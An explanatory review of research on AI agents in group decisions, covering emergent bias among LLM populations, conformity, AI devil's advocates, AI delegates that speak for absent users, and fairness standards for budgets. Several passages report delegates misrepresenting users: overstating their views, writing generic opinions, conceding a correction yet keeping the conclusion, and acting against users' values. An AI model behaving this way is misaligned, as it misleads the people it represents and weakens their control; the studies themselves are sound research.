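Testing a model alone may not reveal which way a group of copies will lean. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked a letter, gained 100 points if its partner had picked the same one, and lost 50 otherwise. It had a record of its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Even so, groups running on each of four models settled on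 one letter that every agent used.

The letters did not win equally often, as they should if no agent favours one. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time in its first round and 48.7% in its second, both consistent with chance. By the third round, this had risen to 56.3%. The difference came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Small asymmetries like this made M more common, which made M more likely to succeed, until the whole group used it.

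Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established one. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on whether its groups tended to favour the established letter. A letter has no moral or practical weight, and the agents were rewarded for matching, so the experiment gives little indication of how large such biases would be in a budget debate. It does show that a model can appear unbiased when tested one agent at a time and still produce a biased group.

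### The cost of copied votes

Suppose a question has a right answer, and three voters each independently find it 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. The table shows how two more votes change that figure.

| Two added voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8% |
| Two people who judge independently, each right 60% of the time | 68.3% |
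| Two AIs that copy the majority | 64.8% |
| Two AIs that copy one particular member | 60.0% |

The copying AIs don't make the group more accurate, but they make its decision look more reliable than it is. If the three people split 2 to 1, the AIs turn the vote into 4 to 1. Among five independent voters, a 4–1 majority would be right 77% of the time, but this one is right only 60% of the time. AIs that defer to one member do more harm, because that member then controls three of the five votes. Two AIs that ignore the people but always agree with each other, as two copies of one model might, also leave the group at 64.8% accuracy if they are right 60% of the time.

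When a question has no right answer, AI participants that follow the majority put the minority at a disadvantage. Suppose three charity donors allocate 60%, 60% and 0% to orphans' homes, an average of 40%. If two AIs join and adopt the majority's figure, the average rises to 48%, further from the third donor's choice, though that donor has heard no new argument.

In real discussion, following a majority sometimes corrects a mistake. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with chats among three AI agents on close variants of it. The puzzle asks which cards to turn over to test a rule. The AI agents followed majorities more than people did and settled on an answer sooner. They often never considered a card that only one agent had picked at the start, whereas people nearly always raised such cards early. AI groups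 tended to improve when an agent switched to a better majority answer and to decline when one switched to a worse answer, and a single switch was often enough to make the difference.

When exactly one AI agent began with the right answer, all three ended with it in about half of the groups. Human groups in which one person began with the right answer did no better. Everyone ended up right in 48% of them when the others shared the same wrong answer and in 21% when all the answers differed, though these figures come from only 96 groups. The AI agents' stronger conformity therefore didn't make their groups worse than human groups at adopting a correct answer that only one member held at the start. But of 543 AI groups in which all three agents began with the right answer, 35% ended with at least one agent wrong, even though there was no wrong majority at the start to follow.

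The agents in these chats had all privately committed to an answer before the discussion, a standard precaution against conformity that evidently isn't sufficient. Tak and colleagues found that a correct minority answer usually prevailed only if its holder repeated it early. Their further remedies helped modestly. They used small open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might defend a correct answer better.

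### Having the AI argue the minority's case

An AI could also be made to disagree on purpose. A single dissenter can weaken a majority's influence, even if the dissenter is wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which models conformed less to a wrong majority when one peer gave a different wrong answer. Human groups have long appointed a devil's advocate for this purpose, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue weakly for views they don't hold. The same paper describes an earlier AI devil's advocate that improved group decisions under some conditions. The hiring facilitator built by Córdova and colleagues also argued for rival candidates, but the effect of those arguments can't be separated from that of its summaries and nudges.

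Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tried the idea in groups with unequal power. In each of 12 groups, three "seniors" and one "junior" chose someone to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the seniors could award the junior a bonus afterwards. Each group held one discussion without an AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument, usually as a question, about every eight messages. Juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the AI took part. Psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt disagreeing, did not change significantly.

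*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports on 24 groups, half of which tried a further feature. The junior could send the AI a private message, and the AI would rephrase it and post it as its own opinion among its other counterarguments. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so the junior could dissent without anyone suspecting it. These are the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale:

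| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The channel meant to protect dissenters made them feel less safe and more excluded. Interviews suggest possible reasons for this. Seniors said they found it easy to ignore an AI, and juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas without being able to defend them openly. Some also struggled to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, which might not post their point until several messages later. Juniors with the channel typed more, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so the paper's claim that the channel raised participation is weak.

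The two papers' figures for juniors with AI counterarguments match so closely that they appear to describe the same 12 groups. If they do, the benefit of counterarguments has not been replicated. In that case, the juniors who later used the private channel had also averaged about 4.8 for psychological safety without an AI, so their fall to 3.2 was steeper than it looks in the table. There were only 12 juniors in each AI condition, all defending a view the experimenters had assigned them. People with real convictions might care more about losing credit for an argument, or less if their jobs were at risk.

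Neither kind of help clearly changed the groups' decisions, which matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One junior remarked that if the outcome is the same, the group might as well decide without the AI. Counterarguments may have made juniors feel less alone in disagreeing, which has some value. But an organisation could also use counterarguments to make dissenters more content with decisions they still have no power to change. To test whether the seniors discounted the junior's points because an AI delivered them, an experimenter could post the same messages under the label "a member of this group" in half of the discussions.

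A devil's advocate's position also depends on the majority, since it opposes whatever most members currently favour. It does the least damage if it has no vote. In the example with three voters who are each right 60% of the time, two AIs that always voted against the majority would overturn every 2–1 decision. The group would then be right only when all three people were right or exactly one was, which happens 50.4% of the time.

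## AI delegates that speak for one person

A delegate, unlike a devil's advocate, takes its position from one person and should hold that position even if everyone else disagrees. Delegates could therefore protect minorities from AI participants that follow the majority, but only if they represent people accurately and have some effect on the result.

### What counts as faithful representation

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that a delegate is faithful if the group reaches the result it would have reached with the person present. This standard differs from the obvious test of comparing the delegate's messages with those the person would have written.

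They argue that judging a delegate by whether it matches a person's words is both too strict and too lenient. Suppose an absent charity donor would have written three chatty messages asking for half the money to go to orphans. A delegate that makes the same request in one stiff sentence loses nothing, as long as the other donors respond in the same way. The test is also too lenient because no model copies a person perfectly, and a small difference can grow as others reply to it. For example, a delegate might reproduce nine of another donor's ten messages but leave out the one in which she offers to accept 40%. The other two donors might then give up on her and settle between themselves.

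The standard can be written as a distance between two results:

*D* = max | E[*Q*(result with the person)] − E[*Q*(result with the delegate)] |.

*Q* is how good a result is for each member, and E is the average over many runs, because people and models don't respond identically every time. The maximum is over every decision procedure and every version of *Q* under consideration. A perfectly faithful delegate has a *D* of 0, which means the two results are equally good for the members on average, even if they aren't identical.

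The maximum matters because some procedures hide a delegate's mistakes. Suppose three of five members favour letting 16-year-olds vote, and one of the two opponents sends a delegate that wrongly votes in favour. Under majority rule, the proposal passes either way, so the delegate looks faithful. If the proposal needed four votes, the mistake would make it pass.

This standard also requires a delegate to reproduce its user's weaknesses. If the donor would have given way under pressure, a faithful delegate gives way too. A delegate that wins more for the orphans than she would have is unfaithful by this standard, though many people would prefer it.

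#### Replacing people in recorded discussions

Jarrett and colleagues tested delegates on records of 1,662 discussions involving 2,290 people from the Habermas Machine experiments. The delegates wrote only the private critiques of the draft statement, and the opinions were still people's own. The researchers trained two versions of Chinchilla on critiques by 1,828 people and tested them on the other 462. Each delegate wrote its critique based on the question, the person's opinion and the draft. The mediator then revised the statement, and another model estimated how much the person would agree with the revision.

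Estimated agreement with the revised statement fell significantly when untrained models wrote the critiques, but fell little or not at all when trained delegates wrote them, whether the delegates replaced one member or the whole group.

Replacing only one member is a lenient test, though. An AI judge compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques, and even the weakest untrained model scored within 13% of the maximum. When delegates replaced everyone, the shortfall grew to 30%. The researchers observed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest, so a poor delegate can pass because the mediator disregards its critique, as it might have disregarded the person's.

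In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model repeated the warning, while the smaller one left it out, agreeing with the draft and praising its nuance.

No person confirmed that the resulting statements were as good for them as the originals. The models are also old, since a version of the study comes from a 2023 workshop, as cited in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). Jarrett and colleagues intended their delegates to simulate decision procedures before real use, and they explicitly do not recommend replacing people with them.

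### Habermolt

Habermolt, the public platform run by Low and colleagues, does put delegates to real use. It had hosted 140 discussions and 159 agents when they described it in May 2026. An agent represents its user in five steps:

1. **Interview.** The agent chats with its user, one question at a time, about the user's values in general or about a particular topic.
2. **Memory.** It saves what seems important in a free-text profile, which it carries into every discussion.
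3. **Opinion.** At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those that its profile seems to cover, and writes two to four sentences giving the user's view. The user doesn't have to be present or even know about the discussion.
4. **Ranking.** The agent can propose a group statement, and it ranks all the statements that agents have proposed. The Schulze rule picks a winner from these rankings.
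5. **Revision.** The user can edit the profile, opinion or ranking at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows the user one recent action that another model has judged likely to misrepresent them.

The discussions have no fixed end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents next become active.

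#### Opinions written without the user

The standard proposed by Jarrett and colleagues can't be applied directly to Habermolt, because nobody knows what absent users would have written. Low and colleagues instead measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. They converted the texts into numbers and calculated their cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1.

Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of models, were about as similar (0.747). This suggests that when a profile contains little about a topic, models in general produce their default view of it.

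The evidence that the interview has an effect is still limited. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 that agents wrote unsupervised. People who agree to an interview may also have more distinctive views on the topic than people who leave everything to an agent. A better test would have agents write opinions unsupervised, then interview the same users on the same topics and compare the opinions written before and after the interviews.

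Agents with longer profiles wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to the others in their discussion, with a correlation of 0.15. A long profile may be about other topics, and extensive notes on someone's views about schools are little help in predicting what they think of AI regulation. Under the prompt, an agent with no clear indication of its user's view should say so rather than write something generic, but the repeated opening suggests that agents often wrote something generic anyway.

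The winner depends on the agents' rankings, so similar opinions do not necessarily change the result. But each agent's ranking prompt includes the opinion it wrote, so a generic opinion could lead to a generic ranking. Low and colleagues did not compare the agents' rankings with users' own rankings. If enough users ranked the same statements, researchers could check whether the same statement won, and this check would come close to the standard of faithful representation.

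#### Corrections by users

Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions, or they may never have read them. A delegate is meant to save its user time, so users who have to check everything it writes lose much of the benefit.

In the few recorded complaints, some users thought their agent had overstated their views, and they changed "essential" to "supporting" or "always" to "generally". Others wanted the opinion to acknowledge a second option, and one asked for simpler language. The instructions for writing opinions may have caused some of these problems. To prevent vague, balanced answers, they require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid "however" and similar qualifications, so the agent can leave out qualifications that are part of the user's view.

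Asking the agent for a rewrite didn't always help. Of 12 such exchanges, 9 ended with a saved revision. In one exchange, a user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. About half of the complaints followed an email that asked users to review risky contributions, so the number of complaints doesn't show how often users would object unprompted.

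A successful correction can update the profile and the agent's later opinions, but it doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted in similar discussions. Users therefore have more to find and correct as their agents join more discussions. The platform also doesn't record whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind.

### Vague agreement among delegates

A delegate can also represent its user accurately yet help produce a statement that commits people to little. Low and colleagues used two AI judges to compare statements from ten methods in ten discussions. Each judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then chose whether the statement or a baseline written by a single model represented the agent better. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something like a drafted law.

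| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge) | Preferred to baseline (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents, Schulze rule | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry model | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The agents' statements were the most representative but scored only about 2 for actionability, meaning they gave a direction without details. Low and colleagues explain that naming a deadline or an enforcer gives someone a reason to object. The agents had instructions to rank vague statements low, but these evidently weren't enough to make the statements specific.

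How much representativeness a statement loses by being specific depends on the judge. The GPT judge rated the specific statement much less representative than the agents' own, while the Claude judge rated it nearly as representative and far more actionable. A designer who trusted the Claude judge would have little reason to accept a vague statement. Asking the users would be a better way to settle the disagreement, because the judges were models given profiles that other models had written.

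#### Drafting rules for AI swarms

In a larger experiment, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) also found that delegates agreed easily. A language model wrote life stories for 368 simulated people. Each delegate, which the paper calls a "pluralistic agent", interviewed one of these people and then joined a discussion with other delegates. After each round of messages, a separate AI called the Policy Writer revised a shared draft.

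In 1,000 discussions, the delegates drafted three to ten rules for AI swarms, groups of agents that work together with little human direction. The Policy Writer could end a discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth, once another round would change nothing, and it ended all 1,000 after the fifth round.

The simulated people rated how well the final policy represented them at 4.65 out of 5, and 90% of the time it contained the rule they most wanted. But they rated policies from groups where they had no delegate at 3.97, and found their preferred rule in 69% of those. Much of the apparent success therefore came from rules that almost every group adopted, such as requiring human approval for some kinds of action, which appeared in 916 of the 1,000 policies. Some policies included rarer ideas, with 35 protecting agents from punishment for reporting problems.

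Having a delegate in the group improved both measures, but the simulated people were too easily satisfied to show how delegates handle real disagreement. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task of dividing a fixed budget.

### Which delegates gain influence

In the budget experiment, five delegates divided 100% of a budget among four priorities on one of six topics. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and people's ownership of their data. The researchers ran 5,947 of these discussions, again with simulated people.

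They measured influence by the similarity between the budget each simulated person wanted beforehand and the group's final budget. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares the person wanted and *g*₁ to *g*₄ the shares in the final budget, then

similarity = 100 − ½(|*p*₁ − *g*₁| + |*p*₂ − *g*₂| + |*p*₃ − *g*₃| + |*p*₄ − *g*₄|).

If someone wants a budget split 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the two budgets are 80% similar. Halving the sum avoids counting each moved point twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

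An equal split would give this person a similarity of 80% even if nobody had represented them, so the measure needs a baseline. Anthis and colleagues provide one in a second experiment with 6,000 discussions, in which all the delegates ran on Gemini models. On average, the final budget was 74.99% similar to what a represented person wanted, compared with 68.77% for other groups' budgets on the same topic. Having a delegate therefore raised similarity by about 6 points.

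Those 6 points are close to a proportional share. The average person was 31.23 points away from the group's budget without a delegate and 25.01 points away with one. On average, delegates closed about 20% of the distance, as expected if the final budget were an average of five equally weighted positions.

#### Instructions, speaking order and models

Some delegates had more influence than others, however. The researchers randomly varied how each delegate behaved, and in both experiments delegates had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated exact percentages or spoke later in each round. It made no difference whether they argued from logic or from emotion. The table gives the sizes of the effects in the Gemini experiment. The first two rows apply the reported slopes to the full range of instructions.

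| Change in the delegate | Change in similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | +3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | +3.1 points |
| States the person's exact percentages instead of no numbers | +2.5 points |
| Asks for exaggerated percentages instead of no numbers | +2.1 points |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | +1.8 points |

Each effect is small, but together they can matter. If they simply add up, a brief, accommodating delegate that speaks first and gives no numbers would reach a similarity of about 69%, hardly better than having no delegate in the group. A long-winded, stubborn one that speaks last and gives exact numbers would reach about 80%.

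Exaggerating had no advantage over stating the person's real percentages. The real percentages did significantly better in the experiment with models from several companies, and the two did about equally well in the Gemini experiment. A user therefore has little reason to ask a delegate to misstate their preferences, at least with this Policy Writer.

A delegate's influence also depended on the model it ran on. In a comparison of models from five companies, delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly. Within the Gemini family, the most influential model was 1.3 points ahead of the least influential. If users choose their own models, those with access to better ones could get more of what they want.

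#### Influence through the Policy Writer

All of these effects depended on the Policy Writer, the AI that read the discussion and set the final percentages, so the results may show what sways it more than what persuades other delegates. The last speaker's message comes just before each new draft, and an exact percentage is easier to copy into a budget than a general argument. The Policy Writer also had instructions to move at least one priority by ten points or more in most revisions, which may have favored whoever asked for a change last. Researchers could test this by replacing the Policy Writer with a simple average of the delegates' final positions.

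The cooperativeness result is partly due to how influence is measured. The instructions for the most cooperative delegates encouraged them to offer compromises and change position openly, but the score rewarded staying close to what the user wanted beforehand. A delegate that conceded to a good argument would lose points even if its user would have conceded too, in which case conceding would represent the user faithfully.

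Users who learned about these effects could still try to exploit them. If one person tells their delegate to write at length and refuse compromises, that person gains at the others' expense. If everyone does this, the advantages may cancel out and leave a longer, less cooperative discussion. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a fixed speaking budget. Rotating the speaking order and limiting message length would be simple first steps, but nobody has tested whether they make influence more equal.

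### What people thought of their delegates

Anthis and colleagues also ran the budget task with 746 people in the United States. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic.

| | Direct discussion | Delegate | Single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Wrote messages in the discussion | Gave an interview, then watched | Gave an interview, then watched |
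| Other views | Four AI agents playing other people | Four other AI delegates | Interviews with four simulated people |
| Who set the final budget | Policy Writer | Policy Writer | Policy Writer |
| Satisfaction (1–10) | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |

The direct discussion had one human and four AI agents, so participants' preference for it over sending a delegate doesn't establish how they would compare a delegate with a discussion among people, such as a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked them to imagine that choice, they split about evenly, but they had not experienced a human discussion in the study. Some may also have found the discussion with AI agents harder than one with people would be, and one participant complained that it was difficult to keep up with the bots.

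Direct discussion and delegates did not differ significantly on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the process. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 standard deviations in favor of delegates to 0.12 in favor of direct discussion, so any difference is probably small. Both scored higher than the single AI.

According to the paper's summary, delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of a questionnaire given after each process, the most favourable of three satisfaction measures. The figure is about 58% for the final comparison of all three processes and 40% for the ratings during the discussions. People were more satisfied with delegates than with the single AI on every measure, but the size of the improvement depends on when they were asked.

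#### Accuracy and presence

Participants generally agreed that their delegates had represented them accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't have said. But differences in these judgements explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, so a more accurate delegate might not satisfy people who want to take part themselves. Some participants mentioned a loss of agency, and one felt that their delegate had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative delegates had a more favourable view of being represented, relative to direct discussion, than the average participant did.

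The budgets people wanted also shifted slightly more after a direct discussion (15.4 points on average) than after a discussion by delegates (13.9 points). Some of each shift may reflect inconsistent answers rather than changed minds, since people rarely divide 100 points exactly the same way twice. The difference of 1.5 points is therefore more informative than either total.

People can change their minds during a meeting, which makes them harder to represent faithfully. A delegate has to predict what its person would have accepted after hearing the arguments, and the person's earlier preferences are an incomplete guide. Anthis and colleagues instructed delegates to adapt where their person plausibly would, but never to claim that the person had changed position or accepted a proposal. These instructions guard against invented consent, but the study didn't check whether the delegates' predictions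 were right. Researchers could check by having a person and their delegate follow the same discussion separately and comparing their final budgets.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

People could also stay in the discussion and use an AI for help. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same model in a bargaining game. Three players held coloured chips that each valued differently, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. After nine turns, players kept any value they had gained.

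The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of help, and decided on every turn whether to use it. An advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had planned. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't change it. The other players couldn't tell when someone was using an AI.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
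|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group gains compared with unaided groups | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| Joint gain from each accepted AI-assisted offer | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain from each accepted manual offer | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Group gains are fractions of the most each group could have earned, and unaided groups averaged 0.537. The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI at all. Players who preferred the advisor often said they liked keeping control.

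Zhu and colleagues conclude that people prefer advisors but do better with delegates. The evidence is strong only for the preference. The gain with delegates had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons. The unaided groups also came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without help. In simulated games in which the AI made every move, groups averaged 0.595, less than the 0.621 implied for groups that used delegates on only about half of their offers. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the difference is another reason to doubt the exact size of the benefit.

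The proposed explanation is a "human filter", in which people weaken good advice before acting on it. Players changed 29% of the advisor's offers, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30% revised an offer after hearing from the coach, and players nearly always kept to their decision to accept or decline when the coach disagreed. Time pressure may have contributed, because the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond.

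But the filter explains only part of the pattern. Accepted AI-assisted offers were almost equally common with advisors (158) and delegates (160), and almost equally valuable. The larger difference was in the offers players made on their own, which were worth more in games with delegates. The researchers suggest that delegates' bolder offers improved everyone's trading, but acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play without help in those games.

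The game also made it unusually easy for the AI to represent its player. The AI knew exactly what each chip was worth to the player and had to increase a single total, so it didn't need to interview the player or interpret a profile. If the delegates did help, it was by making offers that their players would not have made, which makes them unfaithful by the standard of Jarrett and colleagues. That seems harmless if a player only wants to earn more, but players also favoured even, one-for-one swaps, perhaps because they cared about fairness or wanted the others to trust them. A delegate that ignores such concerns may earn its user more while acting against the user's values.

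Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts on its own unless its user vetoes the move within a set time. Users could then stop a trade they considered unfair without approving every move. This protection would depend on how often they checked what the delegate was doing. On Habermolt, where users could correct their agents at any time, more than 90% never changed an opinion.

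## Egalitarian and utilitarian AI personas in budget decisions

A delegate tries to get what one person wants, but an AI can also join a budget discussion with instructions to follow a standard for treating everyone, such as "egalitarian" or "utilitarian". The word "egalitarian" alone covers several rules, and different standards can lead to opposite budgets for the same people. Anyone judging such an AI therefore first has to write its standard as a formula.

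### Five ways to divide one budget

Suppose a town has 100 units of money for two projects, a swimming pool (X) and a bus service (Y). Ann and Bob each gain 1 unit of benefit for every unit spent on the pool, and nothing from the bus. Cara gains 3 for every unit spent on the bus, and nothing from the pool. If the pool gets *x*, the gains of Ann, Bob and Cara are

*a* = *x*, *b* = *x* and *c* = 3(100 − *x*).

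| Standard | Rule | X/Y split | Gains of Ann, Bob and Cara | Total gain | X/Y split if Cara gains only 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice | The budget most members rank first | 100/0 | 100, 100, 0 | 200 | 100/0 |
| Utilitarian | Maximise *a* + *b* + *c* | 0/100 | 0, 0, 300 | 300 | 100/0 |
| Maximin | Maximise the smallest of *a*, *b* and *c* | 75/25 | 75, 75, 75 | 225 | 50/50 |
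| Nash | Maximise *a* × *b* × *c* | 67/33 | 67, 67, 100 | 233 | 67/33 |
| Equal split | The same amount for each project | 50/50 | 50, 50, 150 | 250 | 50/50 |

When one unit moves from the pool to the bus, Ann and Bob each lose 1 and Cara gains 3, so the utilitarian standard moves everything to the bus. Maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. This happens when *x* = 3(100 − *x*), because moving money either way would leave someone with less than 75. The Nash standard is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used the product in his theory of bargaining. Here the product is 3*x*²(100 − *x*), which peaks when the pool gets two thirds of the money.

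The Nash split is also the average of the three residents' favourite budgets (100/0, 100/0 and 0/100). If each resident voted for their favourite and the group averaged the votes, as the charity donors did with their splits, they would reach the Nash budget without anyone arguing for it. This works because each resident benefits from only one project.

An AI prompted only to be "egalitarian" could defend either 50/50, which gives the projects equal money, or 75/25, which gives the people equal gains. Equal gains and maximin can also favour different divisions. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which two people divide three items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person takes the third item, the second takes the first item, and they throw the remaining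 one away, each has exactly 35. If the first person instead takes the first item and the second takes the other two, they have 45 and 65. Maximin favours this second division because the worse-off person has 45 rather than 35, while strict equality favours the first, even though it wastes an item.

Maximin can also give someone less than a proportional share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called proportionality, which requires that each of *n* people receive at least 1/*n* of the value they would get from having everything. Cara would gain 300 if the whole budget went to the bus, so her proportional share is 100. The Nash budget gives her exactly that, but maximin gives her only 75. Cara benefits a lot from money spent on the bus, so under maximin a small amount is enough to keep her level with the others.

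The last column of the table shows what happens if Cara gains only 1 per unit. The utilitarian budget reverses completely once her gain falls below 2. Maximin doubles the bus's share, because Cara now needs more money to reach the same gain. The Nash budget does not change. A utilitarian AI would therefore oppose the majority in the first town and side with it in the second, and an observer who saw only the second town could think the AI simply follows the majority.

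### Comparing one person's benefits with another's

The calculation counts three units of benefit to Cara the same as three units to Ann, but no instrument measures benefit in a common unit. If the residents rate the projects out of ten, one person's 9 may reflect the same enthusiasm as another's 6. Asking how much they would pay puts their answers in a common unit, but a rich resident can offer more than a poor one for a project that matters less to them.

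Residents could also deliberately misstate their benefits. If Cara gains 1 per unit but claims 3, the utilitarian standard moves the whole budget from the pool to the bus. Under maximin, she would do better to understate her benefit. If she gains 3 per unit but claims 1, the bus gets 50 instead of 25, and her true gain rises from 75 to 150.

*FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a system for dividing food recommendations within a household, measured both effects in 100 households of four. Doubling one member's stated benefits changed 35% of the utilitarian assignments and raised that member's true benefit by 16%. Halving them changed 41% of the egalitarian assignments and raised the member's true benefit by 13%. Neither change affected the Nash rule's assignments, because multiplying one person's gains by a constant multiplies the product of gains for every option by the same factor and leaves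 the ranking of options unchanged.

That makes the Nash standard attractive when nobody trusts the units, but the result still depends on the starting point from which each person's benefit is measured. If the town counts 60 units of benefit that Cara already gets from another service, the product becomes *x*²(360 − 3*x*), and the best split moves from 67/33 to 80/20. Somebody has to decide whether existing advantages count, and an AI that does the arithmetic for a group may make that decision without mentioning it.

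### The standards people choose

People who have to agree on a rule often mix these standards. *Choosing Justice* (1992), by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes experiments in which small groups of students agreed on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income they would receive. The groups could maximise the lowest income (maximin), the average income, or the average subject to a limit such as a guaranteed minimum. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose maximin.

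For the pool and the bus, the total gain can be used in place of the average. If the residents required a minimum gain of 30 each and then maximised the total, they would choose 30/70. With a minimum of 50, they would choose 50/50. The choice depends largely on the level of the minimum, which neither a purely utilitarian nor a purely maximin persona would argue about.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant in a game about gathering wood. The assistant could either help the worst-off player or raise the group's total harvest. The "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Participants who didn't know their position in the game chose to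 help the worst-off player more often than participants who knew it, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness.

The two studies offered different choices, so their results may not conflict. Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a high total with a guaranteed minimum, so a participant who wanted some protection for the worst-off had to choose the principle that put the worst-off first. Their participants also chose alone, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had to talk until they agreed.

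In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to design a redistribution rule that would win votes. Players with unequal starting funds chose how much to put into a shared investment, and the rule divided the proceeds. People preferred the AI's rule to several standard ones, including equal shares for all. It rewarded players for what they gave relative to what they had, so it favoured a poor player who gave most of a small fund over a rich player who gave little.

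None of the five standards for the pool and the bus accounts for effort or contribution, which evidently mattered to these voters. In the study, an AI found a redistribution rule that a majority liked. But the AI didn't discuss anything with the players, so the result doesn't show how people would react to an AI member that argued for such a rule.

### Can models apply a standard?

A persona can only bring a group closer to equality if the model can work out which outcome is equal. Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024 on problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had earlier given to people. In one problem, three people share three items and 5 units of money:

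| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person takes the item with their own number and the money goes to person 2, everyone gains 45. Person 3 would still rather have item 1, which is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes that envy but makes the gains unequal, at 45, 40 and 50. Of the human respondents, 55.1% proposed the equal outcome and 12.7% the one without envy. GPT-4o proposed the equal outcome in 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in none.

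Telling the models to aim for a particular kind of fairness helped little. When told to minimise inequality, GPT-4o succeeded about 17% of the time and the other three models almost never did. GPT-4o and Claude did better when told to help the worst-off or avoid envy, but still succeeded less than half the time.

The models struggled partly because they had trouble finding a solution. Their explanations show that they tended to give out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, and that they made mistakes when comparing numbers. When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of allocations to choose from, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem. Claude also usually picked it, but Gemini and Llama hardly ever did. A model may therefore favour equality but be unable to work out an equal allocation. For a town budget, an ordinary program could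 calculate the split for each standard, and the AI would only have to explain and defend it.

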